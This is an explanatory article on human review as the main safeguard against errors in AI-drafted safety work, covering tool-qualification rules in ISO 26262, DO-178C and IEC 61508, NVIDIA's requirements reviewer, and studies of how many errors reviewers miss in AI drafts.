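# Human Review as the Main Safeguard Against Errors in AI-Generated Work

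## When a safety argument rests on a human reviewer

In human review of AI-generated work, a qualified person reads what an AI system has produced, and corrects or rejects it, before anyone relies on it. Engineers and clinicians have long checked each other's work, but organisations in regulated and safety-critical fields now let language models (AI systems that generate text and code) draft much of the paperwork on which safety depends. Engineers use the term "artefact" for any work product that someone can review, such as a requirement, a piece of code, a hazard table or a clinical note. An AI-generated artefact is one that a model drafted, whether or not a person edited it afterwards.

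Having AI generate safety work and a human review it is attractive because it is fast. The U.S. Department of Energy, in *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026), reported that an AI tool had turned a reactor's safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the document for accuracy, consistency and missing information. The department described the principle as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, finds that this arrangement dominates in practice and that researchers have adopted it largely without examining it.

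Reviewers do find errors in AI-generated work. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory had an AI tool write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, which nuclear safety analysts then reviewed. They found that the draft gave the test facility's maximum reactor size as 600 megawatts of thermal power, when the limit is 20. It also described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor, and left out critical information about the facility. The analysts still thought the draft would save about half the writing time. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model, and scored 2 out of 5 for factual correctness, while newer chatbots scored 5. The study collected the analysts' comments but had no full list of the chapter's errors, so it does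 not show how many they missed.

### An invented example: 1,000 brake requirements

Suppose a language model drafts 1,000 software safety requirements for a car's brake controller. A software safety requirement specifies what the software must or must never do to keep people safe. Thirty of the requirements are wrong, and three engineers review the whole set before anyone writes code. These numbers are invented.

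Suppose 20 of the 30 are incorrect. One of these gives the controller 500 milliseconds to release brake pressure after a wheel locks, but the system specification allows only 50. The other 10 are silently incomplete, meaning that everything they say is true but they omit something necessary, and nothing in the text marks the omission. One of these covers a wheel-speed sensor that stops sending a signal, but not a sensor that has failed and keeps sending the same plausible value. Both kinds are errors in the ordinary engineering sense. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) defines a defect as anything in a software product that is "incomplete or incorrect" when measured against its requirements, the expectations for it or the programme's standards.

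### Checking and signing

A reviewer first compares the artefact with whatever it has to satisfy. For a software requirement, that means the system specification above it, the interface descriptions and, if the software is safety-critical, the hazard analyses. NASA lists all of these as reference documents for a requirements inspection. The reviewer catches the 500-millisecond error at this point if they open the specification and find the 50.

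Omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has no sentence on the page to check. Inspectors using NASA's checklist ask whether the functions, inputs, outputs, operating modes and timing are complete, and whether the requirements provide for detecting errors and recovering from them. They are also expected to think beyond the checklist. An engineer who reads the line about error detection will probably ask what happens when a sensor stops working. Whether the engineer also thinks of the frozen sensor depends largely on having seen one before.

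The reviewer then decides whether to accept the item, correct it or send it back, and records the decision. The inspections page of NASA's software engineering handbook, *5.03*, recommends recording the item, the time people spent reading it on their own, their areas of expertise, the defects by type, and whether the item passed or needs another inspection.

The author's role in a traditional inspection is hard to fill when an AI wrote the draft. NASA requires the author to take part in a formal inspection, partly to answer questions about the purpose of the work. The engineer who prompted the model can take the author's place, but may know no better than the other participants why a particular requirement is worded as it is. The team can ask the model, but then has to check its explanation too.

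A reviewer's signature shows that a named person has authorised an artefact for use and is accountable for it, but not how carefully they checked it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes rules for using AI in engineering work, under which recorded human acceptance gives an artefact authority but does not establish that it is correct. Tan wants the record to identify the person and their authority, the parts that AI produced, the reasons for acceptance and the evidence consulted. Even with such a record, Tan guarantees only that no AI draft was released without an authorised person's acceptance, and makes no claim about how likely the draft is to be correct.

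In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model human checking ability as something an organisation has to invest in. They argue that a box marked "expert review" in a process diagram does not establish that the experts can recognise the errors that matter. Expertise is useful because it improves detection, which approval alone does not do.

### Detection rate, misses and false alarms

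Say the three engineers mark 50 of the 1,000 requirements as wrong, and 21 of those 50 really are.

| | Marked as wrong | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirements | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Correct requirements | 29 | 941 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewers find, here 21 out of 30, or 70%. The 9 wrong requirements they passed are misses. The 29 correct requirements they marked as wrong are false alarms, about 3% of the 970 correct ones.

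If the engineers repair all 21 and damage nothing else, 99.1% of the requirements are now right. That figure mostly reflects the quality of the model's draft, since 97% would have been right if an engineer had signed all 1,000 without reading them. The detection rate is a better measure of the review because it depends on the reviewers.

A safety argument that cites a reviewer's detection rate also needs to give the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can find more errors simply by marking more work as doubtful. In a numerical illustration, Gan and Gan describe an organisation whose staff have lost practice and whose automated checker has just failed. When the staff accept a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, their detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no gain in skill. However, someone has to spend time on each false alarm.

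The company in the example cannot calculate what share of the draft's errors its reviewers caught, because it does not know how many errors the draft contained. Its records list 50 marked requirements and 21 confirmed errors. Those records are equally consistent with a draft that contained 21 errors, all of them caught, and with one that contained 30 or 60.

### What makes a control load-bearing

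A control is a safeguard against error or harm. It is load-bearing if its failure would leave the safety argument without support, because nothing else would catch the error in time. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a guide to finding the weak points of plans, similarly calls an assumption load-bearing when a plan's success rests heavily on it. Whether the assumption is vulnerable, meaning liable to fail, is a separate question. For example, a dinner for two depends on the other person turning up, which is a vulnerable assumption on a first date but a fairly solid one on a spouse's birthday. Human review can also be both indispensable and unreliable, so it needs separate judgements of how much depends on it and how often it fails.

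One way to test whether a safety argument rests on a human reviewer is to imagine removing the review and ask what else would catch the particular error before it hurts someone. A good answer is a specific later step that has some standard of correctness other than the artefact under review. Without a separate standard, that step will reproduce the error.

For the brake controller, the test gives different results for different errors. Without the review, programmers write code that releases the brakes within 500 milliseconds, testers write a test for 500 milliseconds, and the code passes. Engineers call this verification, which means confirming that the product matches what someone specified. Validation means confirming that the product does what people need it to do. A driver on an icy test track would probably notice brakes that release ten times too slowly, so if the company runs that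 trial before it sells the car, it does not depend on the review to catch the 500-millisecond error. However, a track test reveals the frozen-sensor error only if someone thinks of freezing a sensor, and test engineers who work from the same incomplete requirement have no particular reason to do so.

How much depends on the reviewer also varies greatly with the type of artefact. A compiler and a set of tests usually check code that a model drafts. In a case study of an aircraft wing spar, Tan accepted an AI-written program for the part's geometry only after it had passed 23 automatic checks. A reviewer's tiredness matters much less for the properties that such checks cover, but they cover only those that someone has written a check for, and Tan leaves the remaining questions of engineering adequacy to human judgement.

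A hazard analysis, which is a systematic account of the ways a system could hurt someone, with their causes and safeguards, is much harder to check. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before deployment that such an analysis is complete, because new ways of failing become known only through incidents, often years after the design is final. There is also no reference answer to compare it with. Siddique expects that five experienced engineers analyzing the same system would draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes. The same fault can also deserve different ratings in different settings. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of a person with dementia.

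Siddique slightly overstates the contrast with software. Code can pass every test and still contain errors that no test covers, and field trials sometimes expose a hazard that the analysts missed. But engineers derive requirements and tests from the hazard analysis, so a hazard missing from it may have no requirement or test. If a model drafted the analysis and one engineer reviewed it, that review may have been the last time anyone looked for missing hazards.

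Dependence on a human reviewer ought to be visible in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An auditor checks whether the organisation followed the applicable procedures and rules, and an assessor judges whether the argument and evidence justify the claim of safety. Neither can learn much about a review from the finished artefact alone. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical when engineers reasoned through one and merely accepted the model's suggestions in the other. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of whether language models could take over some of the examination of safety cases, describes this work as still mostly manual and concludes that the models cannot yet replace human reviewers. In the car industry, reliance on human review also affects how much proof engineers need about the drafting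 tool itself, through a rating called the tool confidence level.

### Bainbridge's "ironies of automation"

Concern about giving people this job predates generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits where machines had taken over routine control. Designers had automated what they could, which left people mostly to watch the machine and step in when it went wrong. Bainbridge argued that people do the watching poorly.

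Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, a tendency psychologists now study as automation complacency. Managers had tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge replied that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can tick a box beside each of 1,000 requirements without properly checking them.

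The other part concerns knowledge, and Bainbridge thought it the more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow every decision at the system's speed, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule the system.

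The comparison with document review is imperfect. Bainbridge's operators watched a live process they could not pause, whereas an engineer checking a list of requirements can take a break, reread a page or look up the specification, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly. For many AI drafts, the reviewer also knows more about the subject than the model does, as the Idaho analysts did about their own reactor.

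Errors are rare here too. With 30 errors in 1,000 requirements, an engineer reads about 32 sound requirements for every bad one. If a better model made only 3 errors, the engineer would read more than 300 for every bad one, and each would make careful reading seem a little less necessary. Reviewer discipline means carrying out the full prescribed review on every item, however many there are and however good the earlier ones were. That includes opening the specification to check requirement 301, even though the numbers matched for the previous 300.

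## How standards let human review replace trust in the tool

Carmakers and their suppliers work to ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety (protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics) in road vehicles. Clause 11 of Part 8 covers confidence in software tools. Compilers and code generators are not installed in the car, but a fault in one can introduce an error into the car's software or hide an existing one. Engineers therefore have to work out how much they depend on each tool before using it.

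Under clause 11, a company can use a tool without further proof that it is good if the company can argue that it would catch the tool's errors anyway. This is reasonable for a compiler, because engineers test the compiled code extensively. But if a language model drafts the requirements and the only check is an engineer reading them, that engineer's review becomes the company's reason for not examining the model.

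### Clause 11 step by step

Under the current edition (ISO, 2018), engineers plan how they will use a tool, evaluate it and then, if necessary, qualify it. The plan includes the tool's version, its settings and the job it will do. The rating from the evaluation applies only to that job. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, explains that the rating depends on which functions engineers use and on the rest of their development process. One language model could therefore get different ratings for drafting requirements and for formatting them. Qualification is also specific to the use. Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools*, says that a vendor can supply supporting material but the user keeps final responsibility, and dismisses boasts about "certified tools" as a marketing hoax.

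The evaluation begins with tool impact (TI), which is whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to reveal one. Engineers choose TI1 if they can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 otherwise. These are the only two levels, although some web pages list a TI3. A model that only schedules review meetings would probably be TI1, while a model that drafts brake requirements is clearly TI2.

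Tool error detection (TD) is the likelihood that a safeguard, either inside the tool or in a later step of the work, will prevent or catch the tool's error. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines TD1 as a high degree of confidence, TD2 as a medium degree and TD3 as all other cases. ZVEI describes TD3 as low confidence, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that it means "other". A company that doesn't know how well it catches a tool's errors therefore belongs in TD3, and needs strong arguments and evidence to claim TD1.

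The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name is confusing, because the level describes how much confidence the tool still has to earn. At TCL1 engineers do not have to qualify the tool at all. At TCL2 and TCL3 they do, and ZVEI lists four ways to go about it:

- show that people have used the tool successfully for the same purpose before;
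- evaluate the process by which its makers developed it;
- validate it, mainly by testing it against what it should do;
- use a tool whose makers developed it in compliance with a safety standard.

How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the TCL and on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most dangerous failures.

### How a review removes the duty to qualify

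A tool that can damage the product is rated TI2, but a TD1 rating still puts it at TCL1. ZVEI gives the example of a program that generates C code from a design model and might translate the design incorrectly. Without checks on the code, the program is rated TD3 and therefore TCL3, and the company has to qualify it. If engineers fully verify the code with tests, reviews and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it), the program is rated TD1 and therefore TCL1, and the company doesn't have to qualify it. The ratings are the same if the company uses a dedicated checking tool, or a second code generator whose output engineers compare with that of the first.

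The generator is the same in all four cases and makes the same number of mistakes. The TCL does not depend on a tool's error rate, which matters only during qualification, a step that a company at TCL1 skips.

Under ZVEI's guideline, a company that cannot argue for TCL1 can either qualify the tool or improve its TD rating by adding safeguards, such as checking the tool's output. ZVEI also warns that later changes to the process can invalidate the argument. If the company stops running the second code generator, for instance, the first one may need qualification after all.

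An AI draft reviewed by people fits this pattern, perhaps too easily. Engineers have to verify software safety requirements under ISO 26262 whoever wrote them, so the review is already in the project plan. The company can also cite that review as the reason for TD1 without doing more work. If the engineers later start to skim because the model has been reliable, they weaken both the check on the requirements and the case for using an unqualified tool. The paperwork looks the same, because every step is still in the process.

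"A high degree of confidence" also has no numerical threshold. A company whose reviewers find 70% of the errors and one whose reviewers find 99% can both claim TD1, and an assessor has to decide whether either claim is justified. In ZVEI's code example, the tests help the assessor decide because a wrong translation usually makes the program behave differently from the design, but they don't help with the frozen-sensor omission.

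### The brake requirements, rated twice

Suppose the brake controller is ASIL D. The company records that it will use the language model to draft software safety requirements from the system specification, and that a malfunction would be an incorrect or incomplete requirement. That makes the model TI2. The company names the three engineers' manual review as its safeguard and uses it to claim TD1. This gives the model a rating of TCL1, and the company starts work.

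At this point nobody has tested the model or is required to. The 9 errors that the engineers miss go to the programmers. If the company switched to a worse model that made 60 errors and the engineers still found 70% of them, 18 would reach the programmers. The company would have to revisit its evaluation because the tool had changed, but it could make the same argument and reach TCL1 again.

Suppose the assessor rejects the TD1 claim because the company has no evidence of how many errors these engineers find in AI drafts, and nothing after the review would reliably catch an omission. The rating falls to TD2 or TD3, so the model becomes TCL2 or TCL3. At ASIL D, the 2018 edition gives the same recommendations for both levels. It highly recommends validation and development to a safety standard, and recommends the other two methods less strongly.

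None of the four methods suits a general-purpose language model particularly well. Its developer probably did not build it to a safety standard, and may not let a brake supplier inspect how it was trained. A record of successful use counts only if the version and the purpose have stayed much the same, but developers replace their models every few months. The remaining method is validation. The supplier could have the model draft requirements for older projects where engineers already know the right answers, and count the mistakes.

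Validation would at least give the company an error rate, so it would know roughly how many errors its three engineers have to find. However, engineers who find malfunctions during validation also have to analyse the consequences and say how they will avoid or detect the malfunctions. A model that gets 3% of its requirements wrong will show plenty of malfunctions, and the obvious way to detect them is to have someone review the drafts. The company would then have paid for qualification and still depend on its three engineers.

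The alternative is to justify TD1 with better safeguards. A short program could compare every time limit in the draft with the system specification, which would catch the incorrect 500-millisecond limit even if the reviewers were tired. For the frozen sensor, an engineer could check that each sensor failure in the hazard analysis has a requirement that deals with it. This works only if the hazard analysis includes frozen sensors, but it does not depend on a reviewer thinking of them while reading.

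The rejection does not improve any requirement by itself. The 9 missed errors remain under either rating until the company adds a check that finds them or uses a model that does not make them. But after the rejection the company has to change the model or the process, whereas if the claim had been accepted it could have gone straight to writing code.

### Aircraft and industrial equipment

Software developers in aviation follow a similar rule. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, they must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process unless someone verifies its output in the prescribed way. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the qualification itself. Tan notes that the level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the software life cycle and on how critical the software is. Of the five levels, the strictest, TQL-1, applies to a code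 generator whose unverified output goes into the most critical software. A tool that could only fail to detect an error usually needs TQL-5, the lightest.

DO-178C is more specific than clause 11 about what counts as a check. Engineers have to meet the verification objectives for the kind of artefact they are checking, and high confidence in their reviewers is not enough. For the most critical software, someone other than the author has to do some of the checking. An AI tool that drafted a requirement would still not need qualification if engineers properly reviewed the requirement against those objectives.

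IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, classifies tools by their role instead. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code. A T2 tool helps with testing or verification, so it could fail to reveal a defect but could not create one in the code. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can contribute to the code. Reviewing that output does not move the tool from T3 to T1. Engineers need evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification. If they cannot get it, they need effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults might cause, and human review can be one of those measures.

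A model that drafts requirements is hard to classify under this scheme. The standard lists requirements support tools that generate no code as an example of T1, which made sense when such tools stored sentences that engineers had written. A language model writes the sentences itself, and programmers then turn them into code, so its output contributes indirectly to the code and T3 seems the better fit. A company that followed the old example would class the model as T1, along with word processors, and would need no evidence about it.

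### NVIDIA's AI reviewer

Chipmaker NVIDIA has published a worked example of classifying a generative AI tool under clause 11. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe a tool that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's vehicle operating system. People write the requirements, and the tool checks whether they are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down from higher-level requirements. It reports its findings but cannot edit anything. The two engineers want to introduce AI as a reviewer before letting it generate safety work, partly because a reviewer's mistakes do not go straight into the product.

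NVIDIA still rates the tool TI2, since it could mask an error or lead someone to change a sound requirement. It claims TD1 and expects an assessment of TCL1. The argument for TD1 combines design measures that reduce errors inside the tool, checks for malformed input and output, restrictions on how engineers use the findings, and later development activities that could catch what the tool missed. The tool's findings may support the case that the requirements are good, but NVIDIA does not allow them to be the only evidence. Its stated argument is that people review the requirements with the tool's help.

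Di Miscio and Saracino divide the tool's operation into eight phases and look for errors that could spread from each. Most of the phases are ordinary software that behaves predictably. The language model dominates one phase, the analysis of the requirements, and they attribute both false alarms and missed errors to it. A false alarm might lead an engineer to make an unnecessary change, while a missed error may surface late in development or affect safety. They set the tool to catch as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms.

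NVIDIA's argument is stronger than the brake company's. If its tool misses an error, the requirement is unchanged from before the tool checked it, and a person still has to review it. That holds only if the person reviews it as carefully as they would without the tool. Di Miscio and Saracino recognise this and list automation bias and complacency caused by the tool's misses as risks. They also argue that manual review alone would take tens of thousands of engineering days and cannot scale. If there are not enough people to do the review, human review is hard to rely on as a safeguard unless the tool takes over part of the work, and then its misses matter more.

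The slides give an expected rating but no figures for how many errors the tool or the engineers find. They describe the tool as "deterministic AI", meaning that NVIDIA uses fixed inputs and controlled processes around the model to make its behaviour more repeatable. Repeatability helps engineers investigate problems, but it is not validation, as Tan points out, because a tool can overlook the same frozen sensor every time.

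### What TCL1 costs

Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, argues that TCL1 means "don't trust the tool", because someone has to check everything the tool produces, though engineers can easily read it as a good mark. When the checking is manual, as in code review, staying at TCL1 can cost more than qualifying the tool. Validas co-founder Oscar Slotosch has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning holds for many conventional tools. A company can reuse its qualification evidence for as long as the tool and its use stay the same, but it has to pay for a full manual review of every new output.

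The saving is less certain with a language model. Qualifying a compiler can give engineers good reason to stop inspecting the compiled code line by line. But a measured error rate of 3% doesn't justify ending review of requirements written by a language model, and ISO 26262 requires engineers to verify those anyway. Qualifying the model would be worthwhile only if it let the company review less, and for safety requirements that would take a much lower error rate.

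Validas is more persuasive about tools that do the checking. It recommends TCL1 for tools that train AI models, if robust independent checks follow, but TCL3 and full qualification for tools used to decide whether a model is good enough to release. An error in a verification tool hides other errors, and there may be no later check to catch them. NVIDIA's requirements reviewer is also a verification tool, and NVIDIA can aim for TCL1 only because people are supposed to check the requirements regardless. If NVIDIA let engineers skip requirements the tool had passed, the case for TCL1 would largely disappear.

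In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) also outlines a development process that uses AI for software architecture, code, tests and reviews, and classifies every tool under ISO 26262. Conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage (how much of the code the tests have run) would validate the AI's output, leaving only a few human interventions. Slotosch describes the idea as mainly theoretical, without practical implementation experience. These checks are useful for code, but tests that cover all of it can still miss that it has no way to handle a frozen sensor.

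### New standards for AI tools

None of these rules was written with language models in mind, and the standards that would address such models are unfinished. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI inside road vehicles but gives no specific guidelines for development tools that use AI.

The main attempt to fill the gap is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned series on functional safety and AI systems. According to DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 will set requirements that extend to using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. Its Annex C covers AI-based software tools. Siddique cites Part 1 as a 2026 committee draft, an early stage when national standards bodies comment on the text. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April (ISO/IEC, 2026). ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, from a project on using Linux in safety-critical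 systems, highlighted the annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It still listed the standard as a draft in June, so a company cannot yet claim compliance with a finished version.

ISO/TR 5469, an earlier technical report on the same subject, separates AI that makes automated decisions during development from AI that only assists engineers. Validas calls the first use more critical because the AI influences code or tests that enter the product. The brake company could put its model in either group. The model writes text that goes into the product's requirements, but an engineer accepts each requirement, and the company would presumably say that the engineer makes the decision. The lower rating would again depend on the reviewer actually making a decision.

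ISO 26262 is also under revision. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft third edition of Part 8 on 14 October, so voting should end in early January 2027. The draft's scope still includes confidence in software tools. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, which still looks possible. Until then, companies have to apply the 2018 clause to tools that were not anticipated when it was written.

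ELISA reported that an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026. Tan, writing in October, still described it as a draft. The standard sets out how to develop machine-learning components for aircraft systems, so it may not help much with a model that only drafts documents on the ground.

### How AI drafts change the reviewer

Siddique objects that finishing these documents would not solve the problem, because clause 11 and the draft Annex C both address whether an AI tool's output is correct and whether people can catch the errors, but not how reading the output affects those people. An engineer who starts from a plausible but incomplete hazard list may find it harder to think of the missing hazards. Siddique argues that such a list does not count as a malfunction under current definitions, and wants organisations to qualify the whole workflow, including who does the first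 analysis and what they have seen beforehand.

The part about malfunctions is debatable. A company can list "omits a necessary condition" in its evaluation as a possible tool failure. ZVEI does something similar for a static analysis tool, counting an overlooked coding error as a failure and rating the tool TD3 if no other check looks for the same kind of error. Engineers could treat omissions in AI-drafted requirements just as strictly without waiting for a new standard.

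The effect on people is harder to deal with, because the TD rating assumes that reviewers catch errors equally well whatever they read. Suppose the three brake engineers find 70% of the errors in requirements that a colleague wrote, but only 50% in requirements that the model wrote, because the model's text is fluent and they have learned to trust it. If the company bases its TD1 claim on their record with colleagues, it will expect 9 of the 30 errors to get through, but 15 will. Siddique has a mathematical model of how this might happen in hazard analysis, but it uses illustrative values, not measurements of safety engineers at work.

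Some engineers now include the reviewer in their classifications. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) sorts uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable the resulting artefact is. It also examines why engineers trust these tools too much or reject them without good reason. For the brake requirements, an engineer could use observability to rate TD separately for each kind of error, and might reasonably claim TD1 for wrong time limits and TD3 for omissions. The tool as a whole would then be TCL3, unless the company found a better way to catch omissions than careful reading.

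## How many errors reviewers find, and why attention falls

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by giving them AI-generated work with known errors in it. In such tests with patient messages and code, reviewers usually missed more than half of the errors. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for safety requirements or hazard analyses, so the brake company would have to extrapolate from other kinds of work.

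### Measured detection rates

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which 20 practising primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of these errors. Depending on the message, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unedited. Others edited the draft but left the error in, so a record of edits is weak evidence that a reviewer checked what the draft said.

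Clinicians at work may run less risk of harming patients than the simulation suggests, because they don't use most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools. In three trials in working clinics, clinicians initially used only 12% to 20% of the drafts, and in one of these they used just 2.6% with little or no editing. But they complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy, so low use doesn't mean they had spotted the medical errors. In one cancer-care study in the review, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

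Programmers did only slightly better. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. One example involves a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The AI-written assertion for it has two faults that are easy to miss. It is incorrect because it compares only numbers with different values, so it overlooks identical numbers, whose difference is zero. It is also incomplete because it checks nothing when the function answers "no".

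Each programmer judged 10 assertions, half of them wrong. They caught only 49% of the wrong assertions and mistakenly rejected 26% of the correct ones. Tossing a coin would have caught about as many errors but rejected about twice as many correct assertions. The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, so asking how sure they were would not have helped find the bad judgements.

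Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. The programmers were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

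In 65 of the 71 cases, these programmers did something beyond the compulsory checks, such as running the code again or asking the agent to look it over, but much of this could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A programmer had to think of entering a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Just over half of the 43 misses came after generic checks like these. In another five cases, the programmer produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

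The results also varied widely with the defect. Programmers fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, so a single detection rate is hard to interpret without a description of the errors. Skill mattered too. The six beginners fixed 17% and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

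*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied much smaller decisions in a classroom. A code-completion tool occasionally gave 55 students a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counted down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a strong correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is expected, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts the wrong ones. Accepting wrong lines was only weakly related to failing the programming task, perhaps because students could run their code and repair it. A requirements reviewer can't correct a missed error unless a later step exposes it.

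The most encouraging figure comes from clinical dictation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Mishearings are probably easier to catch than a language model's errors, because many mishearings make no sense in context. One speech system turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. An orthodontist should notice that, but a language model's error, such as a wrong time limit in a brake requirement, may look normal.

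The experiments on messages and code show that capable people miss many errors in AI drafts. None of them included a comparison group that reviewed human-written work with the same errors, so they don't show that people would have caught more in a colleague's work. The tasks were also artificial. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low stakes and so didn't seem to deserve much effort. An engineer reviewing brake requirements would presumably try harder.

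### Wrong statements and omissions

AI drafts of clinical notes omit information more often than they invent it. In the largest manual evaluation that O'Kane and colleagues cite in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained invented information, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts had relevant content that the notes omitted. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences across 18 experimental set-ups to produce these rates.

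Reviewers classed 44% of the inventions as major, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. That works out to about 0.65 major inventions per 100 note sentences and 0.58 major omissions per 100 transcript sentences. The comparison is rough because one rate counts sentences in the note and the other counts sentences in the transcript, but major omissions seem to be about as common as major inventions.

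Better models still omit information more often than they invent it. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in which 2 of 100 clinical summaries contained invented information and 25 had omissions. O'Kane and colleagues note that when researchers compared AI directly with clinicians, the AI was less likely to omit information and more likely to invent it. A reviewer may be right that an AI draft is more complete than a colleague's, but the draft may still omit something.

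The evidence that models omit things is much stronger than the evidence that reviewers overlook omissions more often than wrong statements. O'Kane and colleagues say only that omissions "may be particularly difficult to identify". Kaufman and Murali, who provide a little more evidence, asked the programmers in their study to rate how completely each assertion described the program's behaviour, then compared the ratings with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect. The correlation was 0.18. They take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones, but it is a very weak relationship to rely on for finding gaps.

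People also overlook things in plain view when their task directs their attention elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. In another study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when they were assessing whether the patient had melanoma.

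Shin found something similar in language models. Four models read 64 radiology scenarios that paired a lung nodule with an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, they reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it only 8% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. These are older models, but the result suggests how a draft and its review could miss the same problem. If an engineer asks a model for requirements on loss of sensor signal and then reviews the result under that heading, neither step may lead anyone to consider a sensor that freezes on one reading.

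Reviewers can at least learn what a particular tool tends to omit. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI note-taking tools most often omitted patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms patients had reported, and suggests that clinicians concentrate on those. The brake engineers could do the same if they recorded what the model omitted, although the record would contain only the omissions someone eventually noticed.

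To continue the invented example, suppose the three engineers catch 16 of the 20 incorrect requirements and 5 of the 10 incomplete ones. Their overall detection rate is still 70%, but they catch 80% of the incorrect requirements and only 50% of the incomplete ones.

### Automation complacency

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation complacency, the tendency that Bainbridge described in plant operators. In a simple flight simulation, volunteers kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system sometimes failed to correct a malfunction, and the volunteers were supposed to notice and step in.

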